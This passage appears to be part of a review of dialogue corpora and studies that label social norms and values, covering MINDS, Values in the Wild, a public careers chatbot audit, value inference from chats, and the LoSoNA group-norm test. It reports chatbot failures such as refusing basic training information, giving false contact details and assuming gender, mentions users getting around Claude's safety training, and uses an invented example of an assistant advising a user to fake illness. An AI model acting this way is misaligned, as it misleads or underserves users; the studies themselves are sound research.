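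Status accuracy is lower than norm-type accuracy in every row, which suggests that a status counted as correct only if the type was also correct. If so, GPT-4o with Norm-RAG gave the right status for about 90% of the norms it had identified correctly (63.6 / 70.4), which may be no better than always answering "adhere". The published instructions also require the model to report "violation" when an utterance involves no norm, so small talk can receive the same label as rudeness.

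### Norm descriptions for existing conversations

The MINDS team recorded and labelled everything itself, and so got little material. Pujari and Goldwasser instead had GPT-3.5 annotate existing Chinese conversations to produce the 110,000 descriptions in their Cultural Context Schema. They call these conversations real, but about 70% come from television and the rest from LDC's forum and chat text.

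GPT-3.5 translated each conversation into English, then listed the relevant Chinese norms, any violations and their effects. In one conversation, a mother objects to her son's girlfriend, and he asks his parents to stop talking and trust him. GPT-3.5 listed a norm that children should obey their parents' decisions, but it labelled the mother's failure to respect her son's independence as the violation. The output included no explanation of why independence outweighed obedience, or of whether a Chinese family would see it that way.

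Three annotators from China judged 726 descriptions from 239 conversations. Pujari and Goldwasser then used their judgments to test an automatic filter, in which several copies of GPT-4o-mini write criteria for a good description, rate each description against them and decide whether to keep it:

| Judgment | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Correct items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
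| The description is relevant | 81% | 88.4% | 91.3% |
| It belongs to the assigned norm concept | 91% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| The norm is kept or broken, as labelled | 60.3% | 66.1% | 81.4% |

The annotators agreed fairly well, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.61 and 0.74. The filter is useful for removing irrelevant descriptions, but a third of the labels for kept or broken norms are still wrong after filtering. In one published example, a husband and his pregnant wife discuss when to go to the hospital, and GPT-3.5 lists respect for elders as a norm. The automatic check rated this annotation accurate, even though no elder is present or mentioned.

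Pujari and Goldwasser also tested whether the added information helps models recognise emotions and dialogue acts, such as requests and apologies. The scores are weighted F1, without and then with the context:

| Task | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Their graph model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, first television set | 45.48 → 48.40 | 61.81 → 64.34 |
| Emotion, second television set | 24.73 → 29.81 | 21.42 → 21.65 |
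| Emotion, LDC text | 60.11 → 62.16 | 54.83 → 57.97 |
| Dialogue act, second television set | 54.15 → 60.16 | 56.28 → 57.24 |
| Dialogue act, LDC text | 67.15 → 68.28 | 65.62 → 71.74 |

Every score improved, by 0.2 to 6.1 points, but it isn't clear that the norms were responsible, because the added context also included a summary of the conversation and facts about the speakers. GPT-3.5 wrote the summary from the whole conversation, whereas the models without context were given only the turns up to the one they had to label. A summary that mentions a later quarrel makes it easier to predict that someone is already angry. A fairer test would compare the same summary with and without the norms, and would base both the summary and the norms only on the turns up to the one being labelled.

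### The cost of finding violations

For the LDC text, GPT-3.5 wrote 15,605 descriptions of violations, about one for every six turns. If the estimate of 15 violations in 1,212 turns is right, LDC's labellers found about one for every 80 turns. The two figures don't cover the same norms, since GPT-3.5 could choose any norm and the labellers worked from a fixed list of acts. But GPT-3.5's poor accuracy on kept and broken norms suggests that many of its violations aren't real, so model-written labels can't reliably make up for the shortage of labelled violations.

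At a rate of one violation in 80 turns, finding 500 violations would require labelling about 40,000 turns. NormHint's generated quarrels contain 500 in about 2,000 turns. Generated conversations are therefore useful for training, at least alongside human-written ones, as in RENOVI. They are less suitable for testing, because a detector that does well on generated quarrels may raise many false alarms in ordinary talk, where nearly every turn is harmless.

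Recorded conversations also vary in how realistic they are. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated or partly controlled sessions may differ from spontaneous talk. Someone playing an angry relative in a hospital can insult a surgeon without consequences, so even the few violations in MINDS may overstate how often people are rude when they have something to lose. The LDC chats and forum threads are more realistic, but few researchers can get them.

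Teams could save effort by first labelling criticism and disagreement, where the violations in MINDS were concentrated. The resulting collection would be useful for studying how people break norms, but not for estimating how often they do. It would also make test scores more stable, because when a test set has only 15 violations, each one a detector misses lowers its recall by almost seven percentage points.

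## Values found in conversations with deployed assistants

A company that runs a chatbot has far more real conversations than any research team could record, because every message passes through its servers. Outsiders can seldom read these logs because users tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied 700,000 conversations with Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model describe the values in each conversation in its own words, then built categories from those descriptions.

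### From conversations to a hierarchy of values

The conversations took place between 18 and 25 February 2025, and 91% of them were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To protect users' privacy, Claude models did the labelling and no person read the conversations:

1. **Selection.** A model graded each conversation from 1, for questions with a single checkable answer, to 4, for purely personal ones such as whether to become a vegetarian. Huang and colleagues kept grades 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations (44%).
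2. **The assistant's values.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values that the assistant stated or showed through its choices, in one to four words each. If a user complains that a job doesn't suit them and the assistant suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".
3. **The user's values.** Here the model listed only what the user had said outright. A user who wants a family reunion to strengthen family bonds gets the label "family bonds". Mentioning that one venue is cheaper doesn't earn a label for caring about poorer relatives.
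4. **Grouping.** A program placed labels with similar meanings close together and divided them into clusters. A language model named the clusters, and the program repeated the process on the clusters themselves. Huang and colleagues then checked every name by hand.

This produced 3,307 different values for the assistant and 2,483 for users. The assistant's values form 266 clusters, then 26 larger ones, then five categories:

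| Category | Share of the assistant's values | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Logic, precision, sound knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, authenticity, wellbeing |

The most common labels were "helpfulness" (23.4% of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%). These do not fit well with Schwartz's definition of values as guiding principles in a person's life. Huang and colleagues count any consideration about what is good or right that guides a reply, which includes the ordinary qualities of competent work. In an example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user asks for a shorter product title for a fake pudding. The conversation passed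 the filter for subjectivity, and the model labeled the assistant's values as helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence.

The rarer labels reveal more about particular situations. To find which values go with which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value and a task occurred together (O) with how often they would if the two were unrelated (E):

r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q))

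Here p is the value's share of all observations and q is the task's. If a value makes up 2% of 10,000 observations and relationship advice makes up 5%, the two should occur together 10 times by chance. If they occur together 40 times, r is 30 / √(10 × 0.98 × 0.95), or about 9.8, well above the threshold of 4.33 for a significant result. By this measure, "healthy boundaries" is associated with relationship advice, and "human agency" with discussions of how to govern AI.

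Huang and colleagues also mistakenly use r to compare the strength of associations. Four times as many observations in the same proportions would double r without making the association any stronger. "Historical accuracy" has an r of 24.55 for controversial historical events, and "creative collaboration" has an r of 20.73 for science fiction, but the difference may only mean that the first pair had more data.

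### Support, reframing and resistance

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also classed how the assistant responded to the user's values:

| Response | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | Builds on the user's values enthusiastically | 28.2% |
| Mild support | Works within them | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | Neither reinforces nor opposes them | 9.6% |
| Reframing | Accepts the concern but offers another perspective | 6.6% |
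| Mild resistance | Subtly introduces other values | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | Promotes opposing values or refuses the request | 3.0% |
| No values | The user expressed none | 35.7% |

When users expressed values, the assistant supported those values about two thirds of the time and resisted them about 8% of the time. Reframing was typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. Strong resistance was associated with users who valued "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism", usually while asking for harmful or explicit material.

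These figures depend on the model having applied its instructions correctly, and a published example raises doubts that it did. In the example, a user insists that Islamic law forbids currency trading and wants a text that says so, and the assistant twice declines to take a side. Under the instructions, declining to answer at any point counts as strong resistance, but the model labeled the response "neutral acknowledgment". If it often did this, the true rate of resistance is higher than 5.4%.

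Huang and colleagues also compared models. Claude 3 Opus strongly supported users' values in 43.8% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 9.5%, while the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 28.4% and 2.1%. They say that Opus remains more "values-laden" on similar tasks, but their figures only partly support this. In creative writing, Opus showed strong support more often than Sonnet (58.7% against 37.2%) but strong resistance less often (7.9% against 10.5%). In software development, Opus showed both strong support and strong resistance less often. Much of the overall difference in resistance probably comes from what people used each model for.

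### What outsiders can check

Six reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the model's list of the assistant's values in 98.8% of cases, its list of the user's values in 93.8% and its label for the response type in 90.0%. However, the reviewers saw the model's answer and reasoning before they judged it, so they may have accepted answers that were only plausible. Huang and colleagues didn't measure agreement between reviewers, so there is no kappa to compare with those of other corpora.

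Anthropic released the hierarchy, the frequency of each value and the prompts, but not the conversations. Outsiders can regroup the values or run the prompts on public conversations, but they can't check whether a label such as "transparency" fits the conversation it was applied to. Even Huang and colleagues worked from totals and could normally relate only two features at a time, such as values and tasks.

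In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports researchers' complaint that AI companies release only the data they want people to see. One of these researchers, Anka Reuel, helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that independently analyses real conversations.

Anthropic has since let some outside groups write their own research questions. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group tried its questions on WildChat and received totals and summaries from about 250,000 conversations with Claude. Anthropic could object to a write-up only over privacy, misuse, confidential information or accuracy. It withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of each group's clusters.

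This lets outsiders choose what to measure, but they can't verify the labels. Anthropic warns that a model forced to judge every conversation will judge even those that give no evidence. For example, if asked about users' attitudes to running, it might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still. The prompts in *Values in the Wild* allow the model to answer "none", but it gave that answer for the assistant's values in only 1.4% of conversations.

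### Failures of a careers chatbot

Researchers can read smaller logs in full. In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025) studied a careers chatbot, built on GPT-3.5, that a European public employment service launched in early 2024. The public soon complained that it gave false information and showed gender bias. The logs for February and March contain 16,908 sessions with 35,641 user inputs, many of them jokes or tests such as "How do I make lasagna?"

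Motnikar and colleagues kept sessions in the main language that had more than one input, no ready-made prompts and no restart. That left 1,863 sessions. From these they selected 187 in which the user disclosed something sensitive, such as an illness, money trouble or migrant status. The selected sessions contain 593 chatbot replies.

Their codebook has three levels: a value, a way of failing it (a "misalignment") and the harm to the user. Five researchers drafted it from a random sample of conversations, and the team revised it as the coding went on. The final version has nine values and 32 misalignments:

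| Value | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Attentivity | Suggests teaching to someone who no longer wants to teach |
| Helpfulness | Refuses to give information on basic computer training |
| Coherence | Says "hello" in the middle of a conversation |
| Constructiveness | Doesn't mention how few people succeed as YouTubers |
| Courtesy | Addresses a teenager as "Dear Sir" |
| Prudence | Assumes that a user interested in nursing is a woman |
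| Sensitivity | Misses the annoyance in "You're not serious, are you?" |
| Truthfulness | Gives a wrong address and phone number |
| Clarity | Lists job titles without describing the jobs |

Failures of attentivity were the most common, affecting 25.8% of the replies, and failures of clarity were the least common, at 6.1%. In the codebook, the public complaint about gender bias covers failures of different values. Guessing a user's gender is a failure of prudence, addressing the user wrongly is a failure of courtesy, and switching between forms of address is a failure of coherence. A developer can fix these separately, for example by specifying the form of address in the chatbot's instructions.

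Each coder worked on different conversations, so Motnikar and colleagues have no agreement figures. They argue that value judgments depend too much on the person for such measures to capture them, but a reader would want to know how much the judgments depend on the coder. The coders noted 1,034 problems, and 585 remained after a joint review. Some of those removed were repeats and others were judged not to be problems, but the paper doesn't say how many of each.

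The researchers also judged the harms themselves, without interviewing any users. They coded only failures, so the data can't show what a considerate reply to a sensitive disclosure looks like. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current models probably lose track of a conversation much less often, so the codebook is now more useful than the percentages.

### Inferring a person's values from a month of chat

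Both of these studies describe the assistant more than the user. A value-driven system also has to work out what its user cares about, and Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested this with people who could respond. Twenty participants, aged 23 on average, chatted with "Day", a version of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to act like a curious friend. The instructions didn't mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages in 8.5 sessions over 24 days.

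Each participant then filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which has three items for each of the 19 narrower values in his later theory. A language model answered the same items on the participant's behalf, using only the chats, and gave its reasons. Both used a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

The model gave exactly the participant's answer 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Rolling a die would be exactly right 17% of the time and within one point at most half the time. Across the values, the two sets of scores had a moderate correlation of about 0.58. The results varied a great deal from value to value. The last column is a form of kappa that penalises large gaps more than small ones:

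| Value | Exact | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Power over resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face (public image) | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The last row shows why closeness isn't enough. Most people say that they like to form their own ideas, so a model can guess a high score for everybody and usually be close. The kappa of 0.01 means that it had no idea who cared about this more than others. (All these percentages fit 63 answers per value, or 21 people, one more than the study reports.)

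The model tended to overstate self-direction and understate tradition. A similar bias, towards openness to change and away from conservation, appeared with the Russian texts that Chetvergov and colleagues used, so it may be common among language models.

Participants rejected some of the inferences outright:

- **Wealth.** The model gave one participant a 2 for wanting to be rich, citing a cheap but good kebab. He had given himself a 5.
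- **Shame.** A woman had told Day that she lived as if "embarrassed to exist". The model gave her a 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed. She chose 3, because she didn't much care what others thought of her.
- **Power.** A man who enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot got a 5 for wanting power over people. He called it curiosity and chose 2.
- **Nature.** The model gave a 2 to a participant who chose 6. He had talked about meditation and expected the model to make the connection.

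The model made a different kind of error when a topic hadn't come up. One man had never discussed national security, so the model rated its importance to him as 2. He had chosen 5, but after reading the model's explanation he began to agree with it. A fluent explanation can therefore change the opinion that researchers use to check the model's rating.

For this reason, the blind comparison is better evidence. Twenty participants each saw two charts of their values without knowing which was which, and 15 preferred the one from their own questionnaire. Some of the other five had misread questions, and one said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, so the questionnaire is a good but imperfect benchmark.

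Yun and colleagues also had a model answer personal questions as each participant would. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6. Answers based on the chats averaged 4.83, those based only on the 19 questionnaire scores 4.62, and those based on random values 3.70. Using a month of chats instead of the questionnaire scores therefore raised the ratings only slightly, and even answers based on random values sounded somewhat like the participants. All these results are tentative because the study had only 20 participants, who were young people recruited through personal networks.

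### Open-ended labels and fixed lists

A fixed list such as Schwartz's ten values, which ValueNet used, would have missed much of what Huang and colleagues found. It has no category for clarity or intellectual honesty, and would group "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy" under self-direction. An open-ended method can also reveal things nobody thought to look for. Through rare labels such as "sexual exploitation", Huang and colleagues found conversations in which users may have got around Claude's safety training.

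The drawback is that similar values get different names. "Technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision" are three of the 3,307 values, and each looks rarer than the idea they share. Huang and colleagues found what they call mirroring, where the same value appears on both sides of a conversation, in 20.1% of supportive exchanges. The real rate is probably higher, because the labels don't match if the user values "clear communication" and the assistant shows "clarity".

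A fixed list of values lets researchers compare people and models, and explicitly record when a value is absent. When a model labels freely, the absence of "honesty" may mean only that the model produced other labels first. Unlike clusters of similar labels, Schwartz's list also comes with a tested theory of which values conflict.

A practical compromise is to identify values without a preset list and then fix the list. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, from July 2026, merged the 3,307 values into 339 and had Claude mark each as present or absent in 309,815 conversations. The sample covered three models and 20 languages and, according to the news site The Decoder, spanned two weeks in May. Values that tended to occur together formed four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. Claude was warmest in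 Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian.

The four axes account for only 15% of the variation, so they summarize any one conversation poorly. The differences between models are also small. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference. If both models' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a random Opus conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet conversation only about 61% of the time.

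Other papers have reused the hierarchy as a list of values. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses 48 of its values to label moral debates between models, and cautions that the hierarchy reflects a single family of models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) turns the hierarchy's roughly 266 clusters into definitions that can go into a prompt, such as one that makes a value the assistant's highest priority. These definitions set goals for other systems based on what Claude did in one week of 2025.

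### Values expressed and values acted on

A label on a reply records the values the text expresses, which may differ from those the system acts on. For example, if a user asks for a prayer, the reply will express religious devotion. Huang and colleagues' definition counts this as one of the assistant's values because it shaped the text, but they acknowledge that this doesn't mean Claude holds the value, and the same assistant would write an atheist's speech for another user. Requests like these also affect the figures for support, because the model often marked persuasive writing, such as social media posts, as strong support for the user's values.

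A reply can also express a value without serving it. The careers chatbot told one user it was sorry to hear about their mental health problems and their wish for a new career. A model listing the values in this reply would probably include "empathy", but Motnikar and colleagues' coders marked it as condescending because it treated wanting a new career as a misfortune.

A model's stated reason for a reply may not be the cause, even when it sounds sincere. Claude stated its values more often when it resisted or reframed a request, and typically named principles such as harm prevention and intellectual honesty. Huang and colleagues suggest that such moments may reveal its core priorities. But a model can learn to refuse certain requests and, separately, to give respectable reasons for refusing. To test whether a stated value drives behaviour, researchers have to change the situation and see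 whether the behaviour still follows the value, for example when honesty would disappoint the user. Logs contain such cases only by chance, and rerunning a logged conversation with one detail changed requires both the text and the model.

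## One conversation labelled under each scheme

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I'm calling in sick tomorrow so I can see my sister's recital. My boss would never say yes." The assistant replies, "Text your boss at seven that you have a fever, and enjoy the recital." This exchange and all the labels below are invented. The labels follow each project's instructions, but other labellers could reasonably choose differently.

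### Labels for the user's plan

In ProsocialDialog, three workers would vote on the user's remark. Suppose two vote for caution because the user plans to lie, and one votes "casual" because people do this all the time. The final label would be "probably needs caution", and the rule of thumb might be "You shouldn't lie to get out of work." A worker would replace the assistant's reply with a better one, such as "It's lovely that you want to be there. Could you ask for just the morning off?" The files that Kim and colleagues distribute store this reply in a field called "labels", although it is a text to imitate, not a judgment. No other scheme here grades how careful a chatbot should be before it answers.

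ValueNet would leave out the reply and use a single sentence, such as "Calling in sick to see my sister's recital." Workers might rate it +1 for benevolence (three answer "yes" and one "unrelated") and −1 for conformity (all four answer "no"). These scores show that the lie serves one value at the expense of another, which a safety label can't show. The two values are close together on Schwartz's circle, but here they conflict. If two workers had thought of the colleagues who must cover the shift and answered "no" for benevolence, Qiu and colleagues would have dropped that item.

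### Labels for the assistant's reply

The Moral Integrity Corpus would not have accepted this exchange as it stands. Ziems, Yu and colleagues, in *The Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC)*, the repository for their data and code, keep only prompts with a question mark. If the user had asked, "Should I call in sick to see my sister's recital?", two workers might have written these rules:

| | "You shouldn't lie to your boss." | "You should be there for your family." |
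|---|---|---|
| Reply | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Expected acceptance worldwide | 75–90% | Over 99% |
| Severity of breaking the rule | 2 (unwise) | 3 (bad) |
| Moral foundation | Loyalty | Loyalty |
| Revised answer | "Tell your boss about the recital and ask to swap shifts." | "Yes, she'll be glad you came." |

Both rules fall under loyalty, where Ziems and colleagues place lying and, in their instructions, the rule about family. The dilemma is therefore clear from the rules themselves and from whether the reply agrees with them, but not from the foundations alone. The revised answers also conflict. The second worker has to write something neutral or in line with the rule about family, and does not have to remove the lie.

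A model following the instructions for *Values in the Wild* might list "family support" for the user, and "helpfulness", "practicality" and "family connection" for the assistant. It would probably class the response as strong support. The user's label is doubtful because the instructions accept only values that the user states, and this user never says why the recital matters. A stricter reading would give "none". Across all the schemes, only the response label records how the assistant treats the user's values. Neither list includes "honesty", and nothing else in the labels shows that it was at stake.

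### Labels that depend on a norm

Labelling the exchange under NormDial requires naming a norm first. Suppose the norm is that employees should ask their superiors politely for time off. The user has to follow this norm but isn't talking to the boss yet, so the strict label for the user's remark is "not relevant". ChatGPT, which often flagged turns that led up to a breach, would probably choose "violated". Now suppose the norm is that people should discourage a friend from deceiving others. The assistant's reply violates this norm, and the user's remark is not relevant to it. Because each label is tied to a norm, it specifies which expectation is at issue and who had to meet it.

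RENOVI has its own Chinese norms, none of which is about honesty. If the exchange took place in Chinese, the assistant's reply would probably count as persuasion. Zhan and colleagues' rule for persuasion is that speakers offer reasons or describe consequences. The reply does neither, so it breaks the norm, whether or not the advice is honest. Its impact is low because the user will probably be pleased, and the rating covers only harm to the conversation and the people in it. A rewording might be "If you ask tonight and explain that it's your sister's recital, you may get the day off without worrying about being found out." This happens to remove the lie, but "Say you have a fever, because nobody can check" would also satisfy the rule. Unlike the Moral Integrity Corpus, RENOVI includes an estimate of how the listener will react.

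A labeller for DARPA's programme, listening to a spoken version of the conversation, might enter "persuasion, 6.4 to 10.1 seconds, violate", using the same rule for persuasion. The user's remark would get no norm label, since announcing a plan isn't one of the programme's ten acts. Researchers can use the times to match the advice with the tone of voice, or with a shift in the user's emotion a second later.

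### The corpora compared

The table covers the sources of these labels, along with SocialDial, whose categories RENOVI extends.

| Corpus | Origin of the text | Unit labelled | Label set | Labellers | Agreement | Languages | Size | Access and licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsocialDialog | GPT-3 and crowdworkers | Problematic speaker's turn | Five safety labels, rules of thumb | Three crowdworkers per turn | Alpha 0.49 | English | 58,137 conversations | Open; MIT licence on repository |
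| Moral Integrity Corpus | Reddit questions, chatbot replies | Question and reply | Rule of thumb, four attributes, revised answer | Three crowdworkers per exchange | Intraclass correlation 0.42–0.72 | English | 38,000 exchanges | Data use agreement; CC BY-SA 4.0 |
| ValueNet | Social Chemistry 101 | Sentence paired with one value | +1, 0, −1 | Four crowdworkers per item | Kappa 0.48, before filtering | English | 21,374 items | Open; no licence named |
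| NormDial | ChatGPT | Turn, for a named norm | Adhered, violated, not relevant | ChatGPT; people corrected a sample | F1 for "violated": 0.66 Chinese, 0.68 English | Chinese, English | 4,231 conversations | Open; no licence named |
| SocialDial | Students and ChatGPT | Turn and conversation | Norm category, status, social factors | Students and ChatGPT | Kappa 0.54, for naturalness only | Chinese | 6,433 conversations | On GitHub |
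| RENOVI | Trained writers and ChatGPT | Turn | Norm category, status, impact, rewording, justification | The writers and ChatGPT | Kappa 0.55–0.68 | Chinese | 9,258 conversations | Research only |
| DARPA recordings | Chats, forums, audio, video | Time span | Ten acts, status, emotions, change points | LDC's labellers | Apparently none public | Mandarin, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Turkish | 6,763 conversations in the Mandarin text | Apparently programme teams only |
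| *Values in the Wild* | Users' chats with Claude | Conversation | Open-ended values, type of response | Claude models | No kappa; reviewers accepted 90.0–98.8% | Labels in English | 308,210 conversations | Values and frequencies open; chats private |

### Why the agreement figures can't be ranked

RENOVI's kappa of 0.68 for kept or broken norms doesn't show that its labels are better than ValueNet's, with a kappa of 0.48. Kappa depends on how common a label is as well as on how careful the labellers are. Suppose two people each mislabel 5% of turns, at random and independently. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so their observed agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, however many turns contain a problem. The agreement expected by chance changes, and kappa changes with it:

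| Share of turns with a problem | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 42%, as for caution in ProsocialDialog | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 14%, as in RENOVI's human-written part | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 80, as estimated for DARPA's Mandarin messages | 0.89 | 0.17 |

The same two people would seem reliable on ProsocialDialog and very unreliable on ordinary messages. Real errors aren't random, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how large the effect can be.

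An intraclass correlation can describe either a single rating or the average of several. If single ratings have a correlation of 0.30, the average of three ratings has a correlation of 3 × 0.30 / (1 + 2 × 0.30), or about 0.56, even though the labellers are no more reliable. A range such as 0.42 to 0.72 therefore can't be compared directly with a kappa.

The procedures differ too. ValueNet's kappa includes disputed items that are missing from the published data. RENOVI's checkers reviewed labels someone else had assigned, which may have made them more likely to agree. The new workers for the Moral Integrity Corpus judged rules without seeing the conversation. NormDial's F1 score compares a model with corrected labels, so it doesn't measure agreement between people. A fair ranking would require the same people to label the same turns under each scheme, and even then the schemes' questions would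 differ in difficulty.

### Converting labels

Labels for types of social act are the easiest to convert. Apology, criticism, greeting, persuasion, request, thanks and leave-taking all appear in NormDial, RENOVI, DARPA's list and Hong and colleagues' NormGenesis corpus, and Zhan and colleagues' SocialDial uses five of the seven. A researcher can translate the shared names directly, and can turn time spans into turn labels by finding the turn that each span overlaps. Turn labels on generated text can't be converted to time spans, because there is no recording.

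Labels for kept and broken norms need more care. Li and colleagues label each turn against one norm, so "not relevant" means only that this norm doesn't apply, and the turn may be rude in some other way. Converting "not relevant" to "no violation" would teach a detector to ignore such turns.

Converting the Moral Integrity Corpus's "agree" and "disagree" to NormDial's "adhered" and "violated" would often give the wrong label, because a reply can agree with a rule that the speaker has no chance to follow. The assistant agrees that people should be there for their family, but it has no sister whose recital it could attend. Severity doesn't convert to RENOVI's impact either, because severity measures how bad it is to break a rule in general, whereas impact depends on how this listener is likely to react.

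Converting between kinds of value loses information in both directions. "Family support" fits under benevolence in Schwartz's list, but nobody could recover the original phrase from "benevolence", and "practicality" has no obvious place there. The moral foundation of care, which covers 51% of the Moral Integrity Corpus, includes the welfare of both friends and strangers. Schwartz divides these between benevolence and universalism, so someone would have to reread each rule to choose. A list of expressed values also can't supply ValueNet's −1, which marks a hindered value, because a value missing from the list may be irrelevant instead.

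In ProsocialDialog, every final label except "needs intervention" corresponds to a single combination of votes, so a researcher can recover the votes from the label. For "needs intervention", the files include the individual votes.

### What pooling loses

Developers could get more training data by reducing every label to "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and combining the corpora, but the labels would be inconsistent. In the Moral Integrity Corpus, the advice to fake a fever would be unacceptable under one rule and acceptable under the other, and the model would have no way to learn why. ProsocialDialog's label would apply to the user's remark, not the advice. Mixing human-written and generated conversations worked better in RENOVI partly because both sets used the same labels.

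Pooling also removes the record of which culture a norm belongs to. According to RENOVI's rules, direct criticism of a subordinate is common in China, while criticism of a superior is rare and usually indirect. An American corpus may label the same criticism differently. A combined corpus should at least keep a field for the culture and, where the original corpus has one, a field for the relationship between the speakers.

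The datasets' difference in size is another problem. The 31 conversations that Sahu and colleagues recorded for MINDS would have almost no influence beside the 58,137 from ProsocialDialog unless the developer gave them extra weight.

Some of the corpora also share material. All of ValueNet's sentences and some of ProsocialDialog's opening remarks come from Social Chemistry 101, so a model could be trained and tested on the same situation, which would inflate its score. Developers can look for duplicates before they split the data by using ProsocialDialog's source tags and the identifier of the original Reddit post, which appears in at least one published example.

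### Licences and access

Ziems and colleagues publish their repository under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which allows commercial use if users give credit and publish any adapted version under the same licence. But users must also complete a data use agreement before downloading the corpus, and the paper describes the resources as intended for research only. A company should read the agreement before relying on the Creative Commons licence.

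Kim and colleagues' repository uses the MIT licence, which places very few limits on reuse. The licence is written for software, so a company should also check the terms attached to the copy of the conversations it downloads.

Qiu and colleagues call ValueNet open-source but name no licence on its project page. Li and colleagues offer raw and cleaned versions of NormDial, also without naming a licence. Anyone can download these files, but without a licence nobody has clear permission to adapt and republish them, so it is safer to ask the researchers first. Zhan and colleagues share SocialDial on GitHub. They promised to release the full RENOVI corpus on publication, for academic research only, and they prohibit its commercial or political use.

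These terms can make a pooled corpus impossible to publish. If someone merged the Moral Integrity Corpus and RENOVI into one adapted dataset, the Moral Integrity Corpus's terms would require them to license it for commercial use, and RENOVI's terms would forbid that. Researchers can avoid the conflict by publishing a program that converts the labels and leaving users to download each corpus and accept its terms themselves.

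## Tests of what the corpora leave unlabelled

The labels for the sick-day exchange don't record how people at the user's workplace treat sick days, which of the user's values should take priority, or whether the user went on to fake the fever. Since late 2025, researchers have run experiments on questions like these. In most, a language model responds to an invented situation and another program scores the response. Only the experiments on agreeable chatbots measured effects on people.

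### Norms peculiar to one group

Most norms in the corpora belong to a country or a language. Small groups also have their own norms, which newcomers pick up by watching. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests whether language models can do the same in a group chat. In some of the chats, people answer bad news with a practical question instead of sympathy. In others, they answer yes-or-no questions with a single word, or name a risk before they agree to any plan.

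The model plays one member of the group and is not told what the norm is. It reads a chat of 20 to 34 messages, including two or three in which other members follow the norm, and replies to the last message.

Winiarek and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro Preview answer each final message in a version of the chat without the demonstrations, and they dropped the scenario if the reply already followed the norm. This makes it harder for a model to pass by replying in its default style, as one did in *SCENE*. But every remaining scenario then goes against an assistant's usual style, so the low scores are partly a result of the filtering.

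After checking by hand, they kept 38 scenarios covering 22 norms. Eight models answered each scenario three times under four sets of instructions, which produced 3,648 replies. A model passed a scenario if at least two of its three replies followed the norm:

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told that there may be a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
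| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Average | 33.2% | 46.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 account for most of the gain. The other six models rose from about 30% to 34% on average. The wording of the hint also mattered. The figures in the second column come from instructions that mention "a repeated local pattern or norm", while asking models to use the chat to understand "tone, relationships, and local habits" left the average at 32.2%.

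While developing the test, Winiarek and colleagues tried telling models to find earlier messages similar to the last one and imitate the group's responses to them. With this instruction, scores could come close to perfect. The models can evidently copy a norm, but most of them don't use the earlier messages as a guide to how they should reply unless told to.

The test has only 38 scenarios, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's 34.2% runs from 18% to 50%. The top two models' lead under the hint is large enough to trust, but the order of the rest is uncertain. The published counts of scenarios gained and lost also don't match the percentages for several models. For Qwen2.5, the counts imply a fall from 12 scenarios to 7, but the percentages show no change.

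Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the replies, including its own. A person checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 85 (a kappa of about 0.67). Of those 100 replies, Gemini passed 29 and the person passed 38, so the true scores may be several points higher. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored all the replies, and its scores showed much the same pattern.

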